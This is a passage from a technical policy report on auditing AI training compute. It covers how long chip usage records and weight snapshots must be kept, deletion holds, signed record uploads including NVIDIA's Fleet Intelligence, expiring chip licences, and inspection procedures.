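Training on the 2,048 examples took only about two minutes, so even with the largest blocks, this one job would produce about 120 TB a day, compared with 800 TB for snapshots of all 100,000 chips on the example site. Jin and colleagues designed the method for short fine-tuning jobs, and it suits those jobs better than it would suit a permanent archive of everything a site does.

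### How the archive can fail

In large data centres, between 1 and 2 per cent of disks typically fail each year, so an archive of 10,400 disks would lose 100 to 200 a year, each with about 350 snapshots on it. The usual safeguard is *erasure coding*, in which the operator splits each file into, say, ten pieces, computes four spare pieces and puts all 14 on different disks. Any ten of them are enough to rebuild the file. This would raise the cost of a year of snapshots from €5.2 million to €7.3 million. The operator also has to re-read the files regularly and compare them with their hashes, so that it finds damage while enough good pieces remain. An operator that takes these precautions could hardly blame a missing snapshot on a broken disk. In the system of Xia and colleagues, any missing file fails the audit.

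Losing an encryption key can make far more data unreadable at once. Operators will want to encrypt the archive because it contains their most valuable models, but if they use a single key and lose it, they could lose the whole archive. Using a new key every day would limit the loss to a day's data, or 800 TB. The operator can also split each key into five shares, any three of which restore it, and keep the shares in different places. If the operator encrypts network traffic inside the data centre, the devices of Cankaya and colleagues hash the encrypted version, so the plaintext can't be checked against the hash without the key for that session. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have the operator store these session keys next to the plaintext.

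Converting an archive to a new file format can easily ruin it by accident, because a hash covers the exact bytes. If an engineer converts old checkpoints, every hash changes, even if all the numbers stay the same. The operator should keep the original bytes and convert only copies. The operator can safely use lossless compression, which restores the original exactly, but should not round the numbers to save space. A raw copy of chip memory is also unreadable without a description of what was stored where, so the archive needs the compiled program and software that can read the archived files.

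Finally, an audit can fail even when every file is intact. Computers round the results of arithmetic on decimal numbers, so accelerators that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. These differences build up, and two runs of the same training gradually diverge. The auditor may then be unable to reproduce an honest operator's checkpoint.

One remedy is to accept small differences, as both Shavit and Jin et al. do. The allowance has to grow with the length of the re-run, and a cheat can hide some changes within it. When Jin et al. applied their method to models answering queries, the rounding differences at 16-bit precision were large enough for an attacker to exploit. At 32 bits, they were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

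Xia and colleagues require exact repetition instead. They restricted the accelerator to operations that always run in the same order, and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, down to the last bit. For a 7-billion-weight model, their whole recording system slowed training by 13 to 50 per cent, depending on the length of the training texts, and nearly all of that came from the fixed order. On the example site, even a 13 per cent slowdown would waste the output of nearly 12,000 accelerators, which is worth far more than the disks. The slowdown may well shrink. Cankaya and colleagues cite software for exact repetition published by the developer DeepSeek, and describe its overhead as "supposedly minimal". Exact repetition would also save space, because the operator could recompute a lost or deleted snapshot from the checkpoint before it and still match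 the hash.

So far this works only on the same type of accelerator with the same software. The archive must therefore record which hardware and software versions the operator used, how it divided the work among the chips, and every random seed. Somebody also has to keep a few working accelerators of each generation for as long as its records matter. Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) offers a way to use different hardware. The operator logs how the original accelerator rounded its results, and the auditor's machine follows the log. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the log takes less than 20 MB, while an alternative method stores 2.78 GB of weights. Cankaya and colleagues suggest imitating the old accelerator in software, but existing simulations cover only individual arithmetic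 units.

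## Setting how long records must be kept

Operators will want to delete old records as soon as the rules allow. If that is too early, an operator can train a forbidden model and then lawfully destroy the evidence. The shortest safe retention period depends on how long a forbidden training run might last and how long an auditor might take to find and prove it.

### Calculating the minimum

The oldest record an auditor may need comes from the first day of a run. It has to survive until the run has ended, an inspector has come, the operator has handed over the data and any dispute is over:

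minimum retention = longest run covered + inspection interval + delay before access + time to settle a dispute

The minimum retention period is 374 days, the sum of a 180-day run, the example site's 90-day inspection interval, 14 days to get access and 90 days for disputes. All of these values except the inspection interval are illustrative.

In the worst case, the run starts on day 0 and ends on day 180, just after an inspector has left. The next inspector arrives on day 270, gets the data on day 284 and settles the dispute on day 374. Inspectors also visit during the run, but the total is still below the threshold then, so they have no reason to secure the bulky data behind the hashes.

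Ninety days is a short time to resolve a dispute. The training run in this example would occupy about 6,430 chips. If the two sides repeat the run on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, they can complete only about 14 of its 180 days in that time. The formula also allows no time for a cancelled inspection, which would raise the minimum retention period to 464 days.

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default retention period of 365 days for the company's monitoring data, nine days short of the minimum. A more important problem than the shortfall is that the customer, who would be the operator being audited, can change the period.

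The length of the run is the hardest value to choose, because an operator can use fewer chips by training for longer.

| Longest run covered | Chips needed at full speed | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 12,900 | 284 days |
| 180 days | 6,430 | 374 days |
| 1 year | 3,170 | 559 days |
| 2 years | 1,590 | 924 days |

Few developers would choose to spread a run over two years, since a competitor who started later with faster chips would overtake them, but a covert operator might accept the delay. Suppose the operator trains for a year under a 374-day rule, and the next inspector arrives 90 days after the run ends. By then the operator has deleted the records of the first 81 days. The remaining records account for 78 per cent of the run, or 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the threshold. The auditor can prevent this by keeping its own running totals from earlier visits, which take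 up very little space.

Shavit calculates that a slow run barely improves the operator's chance of escaping random inspections, because each chip goes through more inspection rounds. But an inspector who finds a hash from such a run still needs the training transcript that explains it.

For transcripts, the retention period should therefore start when the run ends. The oldest files in a transcript are the starting weights and the first checkpoints, and without them the auditor can't trace a late snapshot back to its origin. With the values above, the operator would keep the whole transcript for 194 days after the run ends. If the operator later resumes training from the saved weights, the period has to start again. Otherwise the operator could train up to just below the threshold, pause for seven months, delete the transcript and continue training a model of unknown history.

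### Reasons to keep records longer

Shavit's system is meant to reveal forbidden runs from "the past few months", but some violations will come to light much later. A developer may test a model for six months before releasing it, and outsiders may take another year to notice that it is more capable than its declared training could explain. If the run took 180 days, suspicion would arise around 725 days after the run began. Under a 374-day rule, the last record of the run would have expired on day 554. A former employee may also wait years before disclosing a violation.

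If records are kept for only a short period, a covert operator knows how long it has to keep a model secret. Having to wait that long deters a company, since a model that is a year old at release has usually lost much of its value. It does little to deter a state that wants the model for military use, because the state can start using it at once and never announce it.

Auditors may also want to re-examine old data with better software, since a false training transcript that passes this year's test may fail one invented in three years. Shavit notes that operators have to commit to a transcript without knowing how the auditor will check it. Auditors can build up a secret collection of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, doesn't disclose all its methods. Keeping records longer strengthens this deterrent because a forger has to anticipate future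 tests as well. Retesting requires the full data, though, and usually working accelerators of the original type.

### Reasons to delete sooner

Anyone who breaks into the archive once can take everything in it. After 374 days, the example site would hold about 300 PB of weight snapshots, and after five years about 1,460 PB. The older models will have lost some of their value to a thief, but the training data and methods may not have. Baker and colleagues' proposal is for states that distrust each other, which will worry about theft more than a company dealing with its own regulator would.

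Cost is a weaker argument. Disks for five years of snapshots would cost about €26 million, or €260 per accelerator, roughly 1 per cent of the price of an H100. Shavit expects operators to accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than one of 20 per cent. He also warns, citing the history of arms control, that the strictest verification demands can make states less likely to comply.

Data-protection law may limit how long records can be kept. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. An hourly record of what a chip did will rarely contain personal data, but training data and chatbot conversations contain a great deal. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. The GDPR makes an exception for data that EU or national law obliges the organisation to keep, so an EU operator would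 need a statute that requires it to keep the records. A contract with an auditor or a law of a non-EU country would not be enough.

If the operator has hashed the training data as a Merkle tree, it can delete a document containing someone's personal data, keep the document's hash, and still prove that the other documents are the original ones. However, an auditor could no longer exactly repeat the part of training that used the deleted document.

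### Retention periods in existing law

None of the laws below covers AI chip usage records, but several cover related material.

The EU AI Act requires log-keeping for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that their functioning can be traced. Such a log might show when the software assessed an application and what it recommended, but it would not show what the chips running the software were doing or how the developer had trained the model.

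Providers, who develop the systems or have them developed, must keep these logs for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Article 19 sets this period. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly data-protection law, can override it. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six months as a baseline for planning how long to keep logs. Under *Article 18*, providers must keep technical documentation available to the authorities for much longer, ten years.

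These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

US export law is more directly relevant because it covers the sale of the chips themselves. BIS's *Part 762* requires exporters to keep contracts, correspondence, financial records and other papers about each transaction for five years. The five years start from the latest of several events, including the export and any later re-export or transfer the exporter knows about.

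State laws on advanced AI models deal mainly with safety documents. California's SB 53 lets developers black out sensitive passages in the documents they publish but requires them to keep the full text. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests, and the legislature has since amended the act.

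Financial regulators have much more experience with records that someone might want to falsify. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets retention periods for brokers in Rule 17a-4 and for auditors of listed companies in Rule 2-06 of Regulation S-X.

| Legal text | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk AI systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
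| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs of those systems, held by providers | At least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | The same kind of logs, held by deployers | At least 6 months |
| US export rules, 15 CFR 762.6 | Papers about export transactions | 5 years from the latest relevant event |
| California SB 53 | Full text of safety documents published with redactions | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety tests and their results | As long as the developer deploys the model, plus 5 years |
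| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' ledgers and records of trades | 6 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' order tickets and business messages | 3 years |
| SEC Regulation S-X, Rule 2-06 | Working papers of company auditors | 7 years after the audit |

The EU's six-month period would be too short for chip usage records. In the worst case above, by the time the inspector arrived on day 270, the operator would have deleted the records from the first 87 days of the 180-day run, leaving records of about half the computation.

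The first version of the RAISE Act counts the period from a better starting point, the model's withdrawal. Suspicions about a model can arise for as long as people use it, so it makes sense to keep some evidence of its training until some years after it is withdrawn. However, this works only for models that the developer has declared, so the auditor has to rely on fixed periods for secret ones.

### A schedule with two periods

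The arguments for long and short retention mostly concern different data. The risk of theft and the need to protect privacy are reasons to delete the weights, training data and conversations early. The signed records and hashes reveal far less, and an auditor would need them years later to reconstruct how the operator used its chips. A reasonable schedule would therefore keep the detailed data for about a year and the signed records and hashes for several years. The periods below are illustrative, and the 13-month period leaves about three weeks of slack over the 374-day minimum.

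| Material | Retention | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots, network traffic and hourly usage records | 13 months | Check what a chip was doing at a given time |
| Training transcripts, with the keys and software to read them | 13 months after the run ends | Repeat parts of the training |
| Signed daily summaries, all hashes, list of declared jobs | 5 years | Add up usage over long periods and recognise files that turn up later |
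| Ownership history of each chip | Life of the chip plus 5 years | Find out who was responsible for it on a given date |
| Anything under a hold | Until the auditor lifts the hold | Everything it could do before |

Five years of daily summaries for 100,000 chips take up about 23 GB. Hourly records for the same period would take up 560 GB, which still fits on one disk. The only good reason to discard the hourly records is therefore that they reveal how the operator's business varies from hour to hour. A regulator that considers this disclosure harmless could keep them for five years too.

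Hashes remain useful after the operator has deleted the data behind them. Suppose a former employee produces a checkpoint of a secret model three years after the model was trained. If the checkpoint's hash matches one in the old list, the auditor knows the file is genuine and when the operator committed to it. An accused operator that kept its transcripts longer than required can also use their hashes to prove it hasn't changed them since committing to them.

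Signatures become less reliable with age, because someone who extracts a chip's private key in 2031 can sign a false record and date it 2027. To guard against this, the operator should give the auditor a single hash of each day's records while they are still new. A forger would then have to match a hash that the auditor has held for years. For as long as the auditor keeps the signed summaries, it also needs to keep each chip's public key and the date of any report that a key was stolen.

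### Holds on deletion

A *hold* is an order to stop deleting certain records because somebody may need them as evidence. US export law has a strict version. According to BIS, once any government agency has asked for a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission. This applies even after the five-year retention period ends.

A hold on usage records could begin when the auditor asks for a file, finds an anomaly or opens an inquiry. It should specify the chips and dates it covers and lapse after, say, six months unless the auditor renews it. Without such limits, a cautious auditor could put everything on hold and in effect abolish the deletion dates. Narrow holds are cheap, since disks for all the snapshots from one forbidden run on the example site would cost around €165,000.

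If holds worked perfectly, deletion would stop when the inspector asked for the data, so the minimum could leave out the 90 days for disputes and fall from 374 days to 284. The 90 days are still worth including because the importance of some records becomes clear only during the dispute.

An operator can also learn from a hold what the auditor is interested in. An operator that has broken the rules and learns of a hold on 6,430 particular chips knows that it has been found out, and may destroy the records and leave the loss unexplained rather than let the auditor prove a violation. The auditor could put some randomly chosen chips and dates on hold at every inspection, so that the operator can't tell which holds reflect real suspicion.

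### Who deletes the records, and how to prove it

Deleting files automatically on their expiry date is simplest, but a hold that arrives an hour late would be useless. If the operator needed the auditor's permission for every deletion, a slow auditor could extend a 13-month retention period to several years. As a compromise, the operator could send the auditor the hashes of expiring files 30 days in advance, then delete the files on the due date unless the auditor places a hold.

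The operator then adds a signed deletion entry to the permanent records, giving the hashes of the deleted files, the date, and the rule that allowed the deletion. An auditor who can't find a file years later can check whether a deletion entry accounts for it. If none does, the operator has to explain why the file is missing. BIS already requires something similar of exporters who keep electronic copies of their paper records. Their systems must preserve the original image and log every change, including who made it and when, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

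A deletion entry doesn't prove that the data are gone. The people whose conversations are in the archive will care whether the operator has kept a copy, even if the auditor doesn't. The operator will also want proof that the auditor has deleted whatever it took away. Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere, but there are two ways to prove something weaker.

- The first is to destroy the encryption key. If the operator encrypts each day's data with a separate key before writing them to disk, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. A tamper-resistant security module can hold the key and sign a statement when it erases it. If the operator has split the key into five shares as a precaution against loss, it has to destroy at least three. The method fails if someone has copied the key or the unencrypted data beforehand.

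- The other is to overwrite the disk. The party that wants proof supplies enough random data to fill the whole disk, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. Random data can't be compressed, so a disk that returns every piece correctly has no room left for the old files. Filling a 28 TB disk takes more than a day, which is acceptable for the few disks an auditor might use but tedious for an archive of 10,000. The test also has to rule out that the answers come from another machine.

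### Resold, moved and scrapped chips

When an operator sells a chip, the buyer gets the log stored on it, while the archive stays with the seller. An operator could train a forbidden model on 12,900 chips for 89 days and sell them all the day before the inspection. The new owners would overwrite the logs within weeks by using the chips normally.

Before a chip leaves, the operator should therefore have to read out its log, signed by the chip, and send it to the auditor. The seller remains responsible for the period before the sale and keeps its archive until the usual dates, while the buyer is responsible from the handover. Both need to know the handover date, and recording it is one purpose of the directory of chip owners that Shavit proposes. The directory links each chip's permanent serial number to its current owner, who has to report sales and damage. Inspectors check the directory by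 asking to see randomly selected chips. If the operator can't produce a chip with the right serial number, it may have secretly resold the chip.

Moving chips between two sites of the same operator can also create a gap. Suppose inspectors visit one site on days 0 and 90 and another on days 45 and 135. A chip that moves from the first site to the second on day 89 goes 135 days without an inspection. If its memory holds 90 days of hourly records, the records from the first 45 days are gone by the next inspection. With about 25,700 chips, an operator could complete a threshold run in those 45 days. Reading out a chip's records before every move would close this gap as well.

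Scrapping a chip destroys its log and any physical signs of tampering. The operator can store dead chips in a sealed cage until an inspector has examined them. But dead chips under warranty usually go back to the manufacturer for replacement. In that case, the manufacturer could read the log and certify the chip's condition, if the auditor trusts the manufacturer to do so. Shavit expects that an operator will rarely lose many chips or destroy many beyond recognition, and would have the auditor investigate when one does.

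An operator may also go out of business before its records expire. Article 18 of the EU AI Act makes each member state responsible for ensuring that a bankrupt provider's documentation remains available for the full ten years. For chip usage records, the auditor will already have the hashes if the operator sends them daily, but a liquidator could take over the archive and want to sell the disks. A regulator could require operators to set aside money for storage and to name in advance a custodian, who would also need the decryption keys.

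## Uploading records continuously to a remote server

If each chip uploads its records soon after making them, the operator has little time to tamper with the log, and the auditor doesn't have to wait for the next inspection. Uploading also exposes the replay attack on flash memory. An operator can still restore an old copy of a chip's log, but the chip will then reuse a serial number that the auditor's server has already received. Two different records with the same serial number and valid signatures are unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

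### The path of one record

Suppose a chip on the example site finishes an hour of work at 14:00. An upload system could handle the record like this:

1. The chip's firmware reads the counter of operations and subtracts the 13:00 reading.
2. It writes the difference into a record, along with the chip's identity, the time, the next serial number and a hash of the previous record, and signs the result.
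3. It stores the record in a buffer on the chip in case the connection fails.
4. A program on the host (the server that contains the chip) collects the record and forwards it to the auditor's server.
5. The auditor's server checks the signature, the serial number and the hash.
6. It returns a signed acknowledgement that contains the serial number and a fresh random number.
7. The chip checks the acknowledgement and can then overwrite the record. It mixes the random number into the hash in its 15:00 record, which keeps that record at 128 bytes.

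The auditor doesn't need to trust the program on the host. The operator can use it to delay or drop a record, but any change to the contents would make the signature invalid. The random number lets the auditor date a record even if someone has tampered with the chip's clock, because the chip must have made the 15:00 record after it received the acknowledgement for 14:00 and before the new record arrived.

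The last part of the system is an alarm for records that don't arrive. If one chip in a thousand restarts each day, as assumed earlier, about 100 chips a day may miss a report for harmless reasons. Most of these wouldn't trigger an alarm set to go off after six hours without a report. The server should also add up the missing time across the site, because a forbidden run needs thousands of chips. Missing reports prove little on their own, but the auditor can ask about them the same day instead of up to 90 days later.

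No evidence has to be lost in a short outage. The 64 KB buffer holds 21 days of hourly records, so after a week without a connection, the chips can send everything they have stored. The backlog for the whole site would be 2.2 GB, which would take about three minutes to send at 100 megabits per second.

### How much data the connection must carry

If 100,000 chips each produce a 128-byte record every hour, the records total 12.8 MB an hour. That averages 28 kilobits per second, about half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. Encryption and network addressing add some overhead, but the total stays tiny if each host sends its eight chips' records together.

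| Data from 100,000 chips | Volume per hour | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weight snapshots, in 128-byte records | 53 KB | 0.1 kilobits per second |
| Usage records, one an hour | 12.8 MB | 28 kilobits per second |
| Usage records, one a minute | 768 MB | 1.7 megabits per second |
| Full weight snapshots of 80 GB | 33 TB | 74 gigabits per second |

Uploading full snapshots would take about 9 GB per second around the clock. A very large site might have the capacity, since the pessimistic estimate by Cankaya and colleagues for a site that serves chatbots works out to 40 GB of outgoing traffic per second. But the operator would be sending its most valuable models to an outside server, and the auditor would have to store 292 PB a year. It makes more sense to upload the hashes and leave the snapshots on site.

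### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

The closest working system is Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA offers free to owners and renters of its data-centre chips. NVIDIA first presented it as optional software that customers install themselves.

To enrol a machine, an administrator creates a token (a kind of password) on NVIDIA's website, installs a program called the agent on the machine, and runs a command that connects it to the service. The machine appears on the customer's dashboard within one to five minutes. The agent stores its readings in a small local database and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent needs under 100 MB of memory and less than 1 per cent of the machine's processor time.

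NVIDIA collects much more than a simple activity count. The most relevant figure for a training audit is the share of time that a chip's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are active. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second whose tensor cores are active for 40 per cent of a day performs at most about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP that day. The agent reports 16-bit, integer and double-precision tensor activity separately, which partly solves the problem of interpreting a count without knowing the precision, but it has no separate entry for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

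The agent also reports how many bytes pass over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between accelerators. Heavy traffic suggests that chips are training a model together but doesn't prove it, because chips that share a large model to answer chatbot users also exchange data constantly. The agent's reports also include counts of memory repairs, which could help an operator show that a chip was failing before its records stopped.

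The service has some obvious gaps for an audit. Besides the retention period, the customer controls the enrolment tokens and the alerts. NVIDIA's user guide explains how to get alerts by email or Slack, and how to mute them for the whole fleet, but it doesn't describe an alert for a machine that stops reporting, which is the alert an auditor would need most.

### What the chip signs and what the host reports

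Fleet Intelligence sends two kinds of data, and an auditor should give much more weight to the attestation evidence. The chip signs this evidence with a key that traces back to NVIDIA, so the operator can't fake it by editing the agent.

The activity figures don't have this protection. NVIDIA doesn't describe any signature on them, and the agent that reports them runs on the operator's host. The agent's source code is public, so customers can check what it sends, but an operator could also write a version that reports 20 per cent activity for chips running at 95 per cent. The chips would still pass attestation because their firmware would be genuine.

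| Data | Where they come from | How an operator could falsify them |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and configuration of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | Evidence signed by the chip | Extract the signing key or defeat the firmware |
| Serial number of a Hopper chip, such as an H100 | Agent on the host | Alter the agent |
| Tensor activity, link traffic, memory errors | Agent on the host | Alter the agent |
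| Power and energy use | Agent on the host | Alter the agent, but electricity meters may contradict it |
| Public internet address | Agent on the host | Alter the agent or relay the connection through another place |

Electricity use offers a partial check on the reported records. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the example site's accelerators use about 70 megawatts at full load. An operator that ran them at full load but reported them as mostly idle would have to explain tens of megawatts on its electricity bill. But the 12,900 chips needed for a forbidden run over 90 days use only 9 megawatts, which an operator could more easily pass off as cooling or legitimate work.

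Fleet Intelligence already has a route to the server. To make it a source of usage records, NVIDIA would have to make the firmware sign the activity counters as well. That signing would also have to include Hopper chips, which attestation does not cover.

### The November 2026 requirement and US law

NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that non-US neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence, and said the purpose was to let them verify the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 accelerators, the size of the example site. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* places the announcement in the same week as congressional hearings on how NVIDIA's chips had reached China.

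NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor the exact method for checking locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise firms that ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Some firms may not need much pressure to comply. A reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips.

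The method of locating chips matters because an internet address is easy to disguise. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays. These are harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 km away. But NVIDIA's list of collected data doesn't include delay measurements, so EconoTimes' claim needs confirmation.

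NVIDIA presented the requirement as its own policy. It came 11 days after the Commerce Department's remote-access rule took effect. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), addresses a different question, which is who rents the chips. Data centres that already provide more than the permitted computing power to companies based in China, or in the other countries covered, have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between two connected sites.

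Fleet Intelligence can't show whether a provider complies, because the data it collects don't identify the customer. A customer at the limit would have less than 1 per cent of the example site's computing power and would need more than four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Usage records might be more relevant to the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A provider that claims the exemption may have to show what the chips were running, which an activity counter doesn't record.

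The Chip Security Act would go further by making it a legal requirement, set by the Commerce Department, to track exported chips. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the act in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to approve including it in the final bill, people familiar with the talks told Eastland. Congress still has to pass the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

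The chip industry had called the act's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in a statement quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens that objection, at least for software that reports a location. It is unclear whether Commerce would accept software that the operator can alter.

### Chips that wait for an acknowledgement

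An ordinary upload system lets a chip keep working even if its records don't reach the server. Shavit considers a stricter system where the chip freezes after sending a snapshot's hash and resumes only when the server acknowledges the hash. The operator then can't block the report and keep training.

With a good connection, the delay is small. The example site takes 10,000 snapshots a day. If each reply takes a tenth of a second, a training run on the whole site would lose about 17 minutes a day waiting for replies, or 1.2 per cent of its time, in addition to the time needed to copy the weights.

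A broken connection is far more disruptive. A snapshot is taken somewhere on the site every 8.6 seconds on average, so a run that uses the whole site would stop within seconds of the connection failing. Chips that work in small groups to answer chatbot users would be less affected, because only the groups with a frozen chip would stop. About 0.4 per cent of all chips would have frozen after an hour, and nearly 10 per cent after a day.

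Someone who wanted to harm the operator could exploit this by cutting a cable or attacking the auditor's server. Several independent servers would help if an acknowledgement from any one of them were enough. They would have to run separate software, since a faulty update could otherwise disable all of them at once.

Another safeguard is a grace period, after which a chip stops working if the server hasn't acknowledged its records. If each chip can work for three days without an acknowledgement, the whole site can do at most 300,000 chip-days of unreported work in one outage, about a quarter of a forbidden run. An operator could try to stage four such outages and destroy the buffered records each time, so the firmware should also limit the total time a chip can work without acknowledgement. A limit of nine days per chip per year would allow 900,000 chip-days, still below the 1.16 million that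 the forbidden run requires. But these limits would also stop an honest operator's work during a long accidental outage.

### Licences that expire

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) describes *offline licensing*, the approach behind Petrie's scheme of renewable licences. The licence is a short signed file, so someone can carry it into a building with no internet connection. For usage records, the regulator could renew a chip's licence only after receiving and confirming the chip's latest reports. If the reports stayed unconfirmed, the chip would lose some or all of its function when the licence expired.

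A licence has to expire before a forbidden run could finish. A 30-day licence would be far too long for the example site, because 100,000 chips could do 3 million chip-days of work in that time. A seven-day licence would allow 700,000 chip-days, about 60 per cent of the threshold. The regulator would then issue 5.2 million licences a year. This is manageable because an ordinary server can sign a week's supply in minutes.

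Each licence must work on only one chip, and only once. Otherwise, an operator could copy licences or save old ones for later. The chip therefore has to keep a list of used licences in its protected memory. It should also measure a licence in operations or running time rather than calendar dates, unless it has a clock that the operator can't turn back.

Unlicensed chips could slow down instead of stopping completely. If they ran at a tenth of their normal speed, the whole example site would take 116 days to reach the threshold, longer than the 90 days between inspections. Hospitals or banks that rented the chips could keep a reduced service going. The regulator would still have a great deal of power over every customer on the site, including those with no connection to the suspected violation.

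### Sites without an internet connection

Military and intelligence agencies often keep sensitive computers off the internet, as do some companies. They are unlikely to connect these computers just to satisfy an auditor, particularly a foreign one. The operator could instead install a *data diode*, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The auditor would receive the records and notice when they stopped, but could not confirm receipt through the link, so the chips would have to overwrite old records after a fixed time instead of waiting for confirmation.

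An employee could also copy the records to a portable drive and send them from another building. All hourly records for 90 days take up about 28 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But if the employee sends them only every 90 days, uploading has little advantage over collecting the records during an inspection.

Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode that writes its data to CSV or JSON files. An engineer could use these files to diagnose a fault, but an operator could change the figures in a text editor. If the chip signed the records before they were exported, an auditor could detect any changes to the figures.

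### A central store worth stealing

A server with detailed records from many sites would attract spies and criminals. They could use hourly activity figures to work out when a company started a large training run, how long it lasted, and how busy its chatbot was. Fleet Intelligence also collects host names, internal network addresses and the versions of installed software, which a thief could use to find machines with known security flaws.

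The auditor doesn't need most of this. A system for usage records could leave the network details on site and encrypt the records so that only the auditor could read them. The operator could reduce the risk further by uploading only a daily hash of each chip's records, or 3.2 MB a day for the whole site. A thief would learn almost nothing from the hashes, and the auditor could still notice a missing one and later check that the operator hadn't changed the records. But the auditor would no longer see a suspicious rise in activity as it happened.

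### The dispute over backdoors

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors, and when it introduced its monitoring software, it repeated that they have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

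Fleet Intelligence's published design is consistent with that denial. Customers install the agent, can inspect its code, and can see what it sends. According to NVIDIA, the software can't change a chip's configuration or operation. This offers some reassurance about the agent, but customers can't check the chip's firmware in the same way. NVIDIA also now requires some cloud providers to use the service, which was previously optional for them.

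Uploading signed records reveals how a chip is used but does not by itself give anyone control over it. If the chip must also receive an acknowledgement or a new licence to keep running, an outside party can stop it, even if the manufacturer documents the feature openly. A government that fears sanctions or war could reasonably call this a kill switch. Several countries could share control so that no single one could withhold a licence, but the chip's owner would still depend on them.

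Buyers might switch to chips without such controls. In a Townhall column, a former congressman compares the new proposals to the satellite export restrictions of 1998, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. US law already kept NVIDIA's best chips out of China, so these shipments don't show that buyers object to monitoring. The satellite precedent is more worrying, because an audit system can't account for computing done on chips that never send it records.

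## Retrieving records during an inspection

Uploads can't replace inspections entirely, because an operator that has extracted a chip's private key or disabled its logging firmware can send false records that pass every remote check. Shavit thinks remote reporting may deter most operators but not a well-resourced one, so he also wants inspectors to look for physical damage. To reach a key inside a processor, an attacker typically has to open the package and cut or etch away material, which leaves marks that are nearly impossible to hide.

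### The procedure in order

Suppose inspectors come to the example site after 90 days and want to check 200 of the 100,000 chips. (The right number depends on the size of run they want to catch, and 200 is only an illustration.)

1. The operator commits to its records. It puts the logs of all 100,000 chips, and its declaration of what each chip did, into one Merkle tree and gives the auditor the final hash.
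2. The auditor draws 200 serial numbers at random and names them.
3. The operator saves its work and stops the jobs on those chips. From then on, nobody may reset, update, move or unplug them.
4. The inspectors compare the serial number on each board, and the one the chip reports electronically, with the auditor's register.
5. They send each chip a fresh random number, read out its signed log and check the signatures. The operator supplies 17 hashes per chip to prove that the log matches the commitment.
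6. They examine the chip and its seals for tampering.
7. They compare the logs with the operator's declarations.

Steps 4 to 6 follow Shavit.

In the last step, the inspectors look for contradictions. If the operator declared a chip idle in March but its log shows full activity, the operator has to explain the difference. The operator also has to match every weight snapshot in the log to a training transcript, and checking the transcripts can continue for weeks after the inspectors leave.

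The 200 logs total only 55 MB, so reading them is quick, but the physical work takes much longer. Shavit expects one inspector to verify at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. At that rate, ten inspectors would need a week to verify 200 chips.

### Why the operator has to commit first

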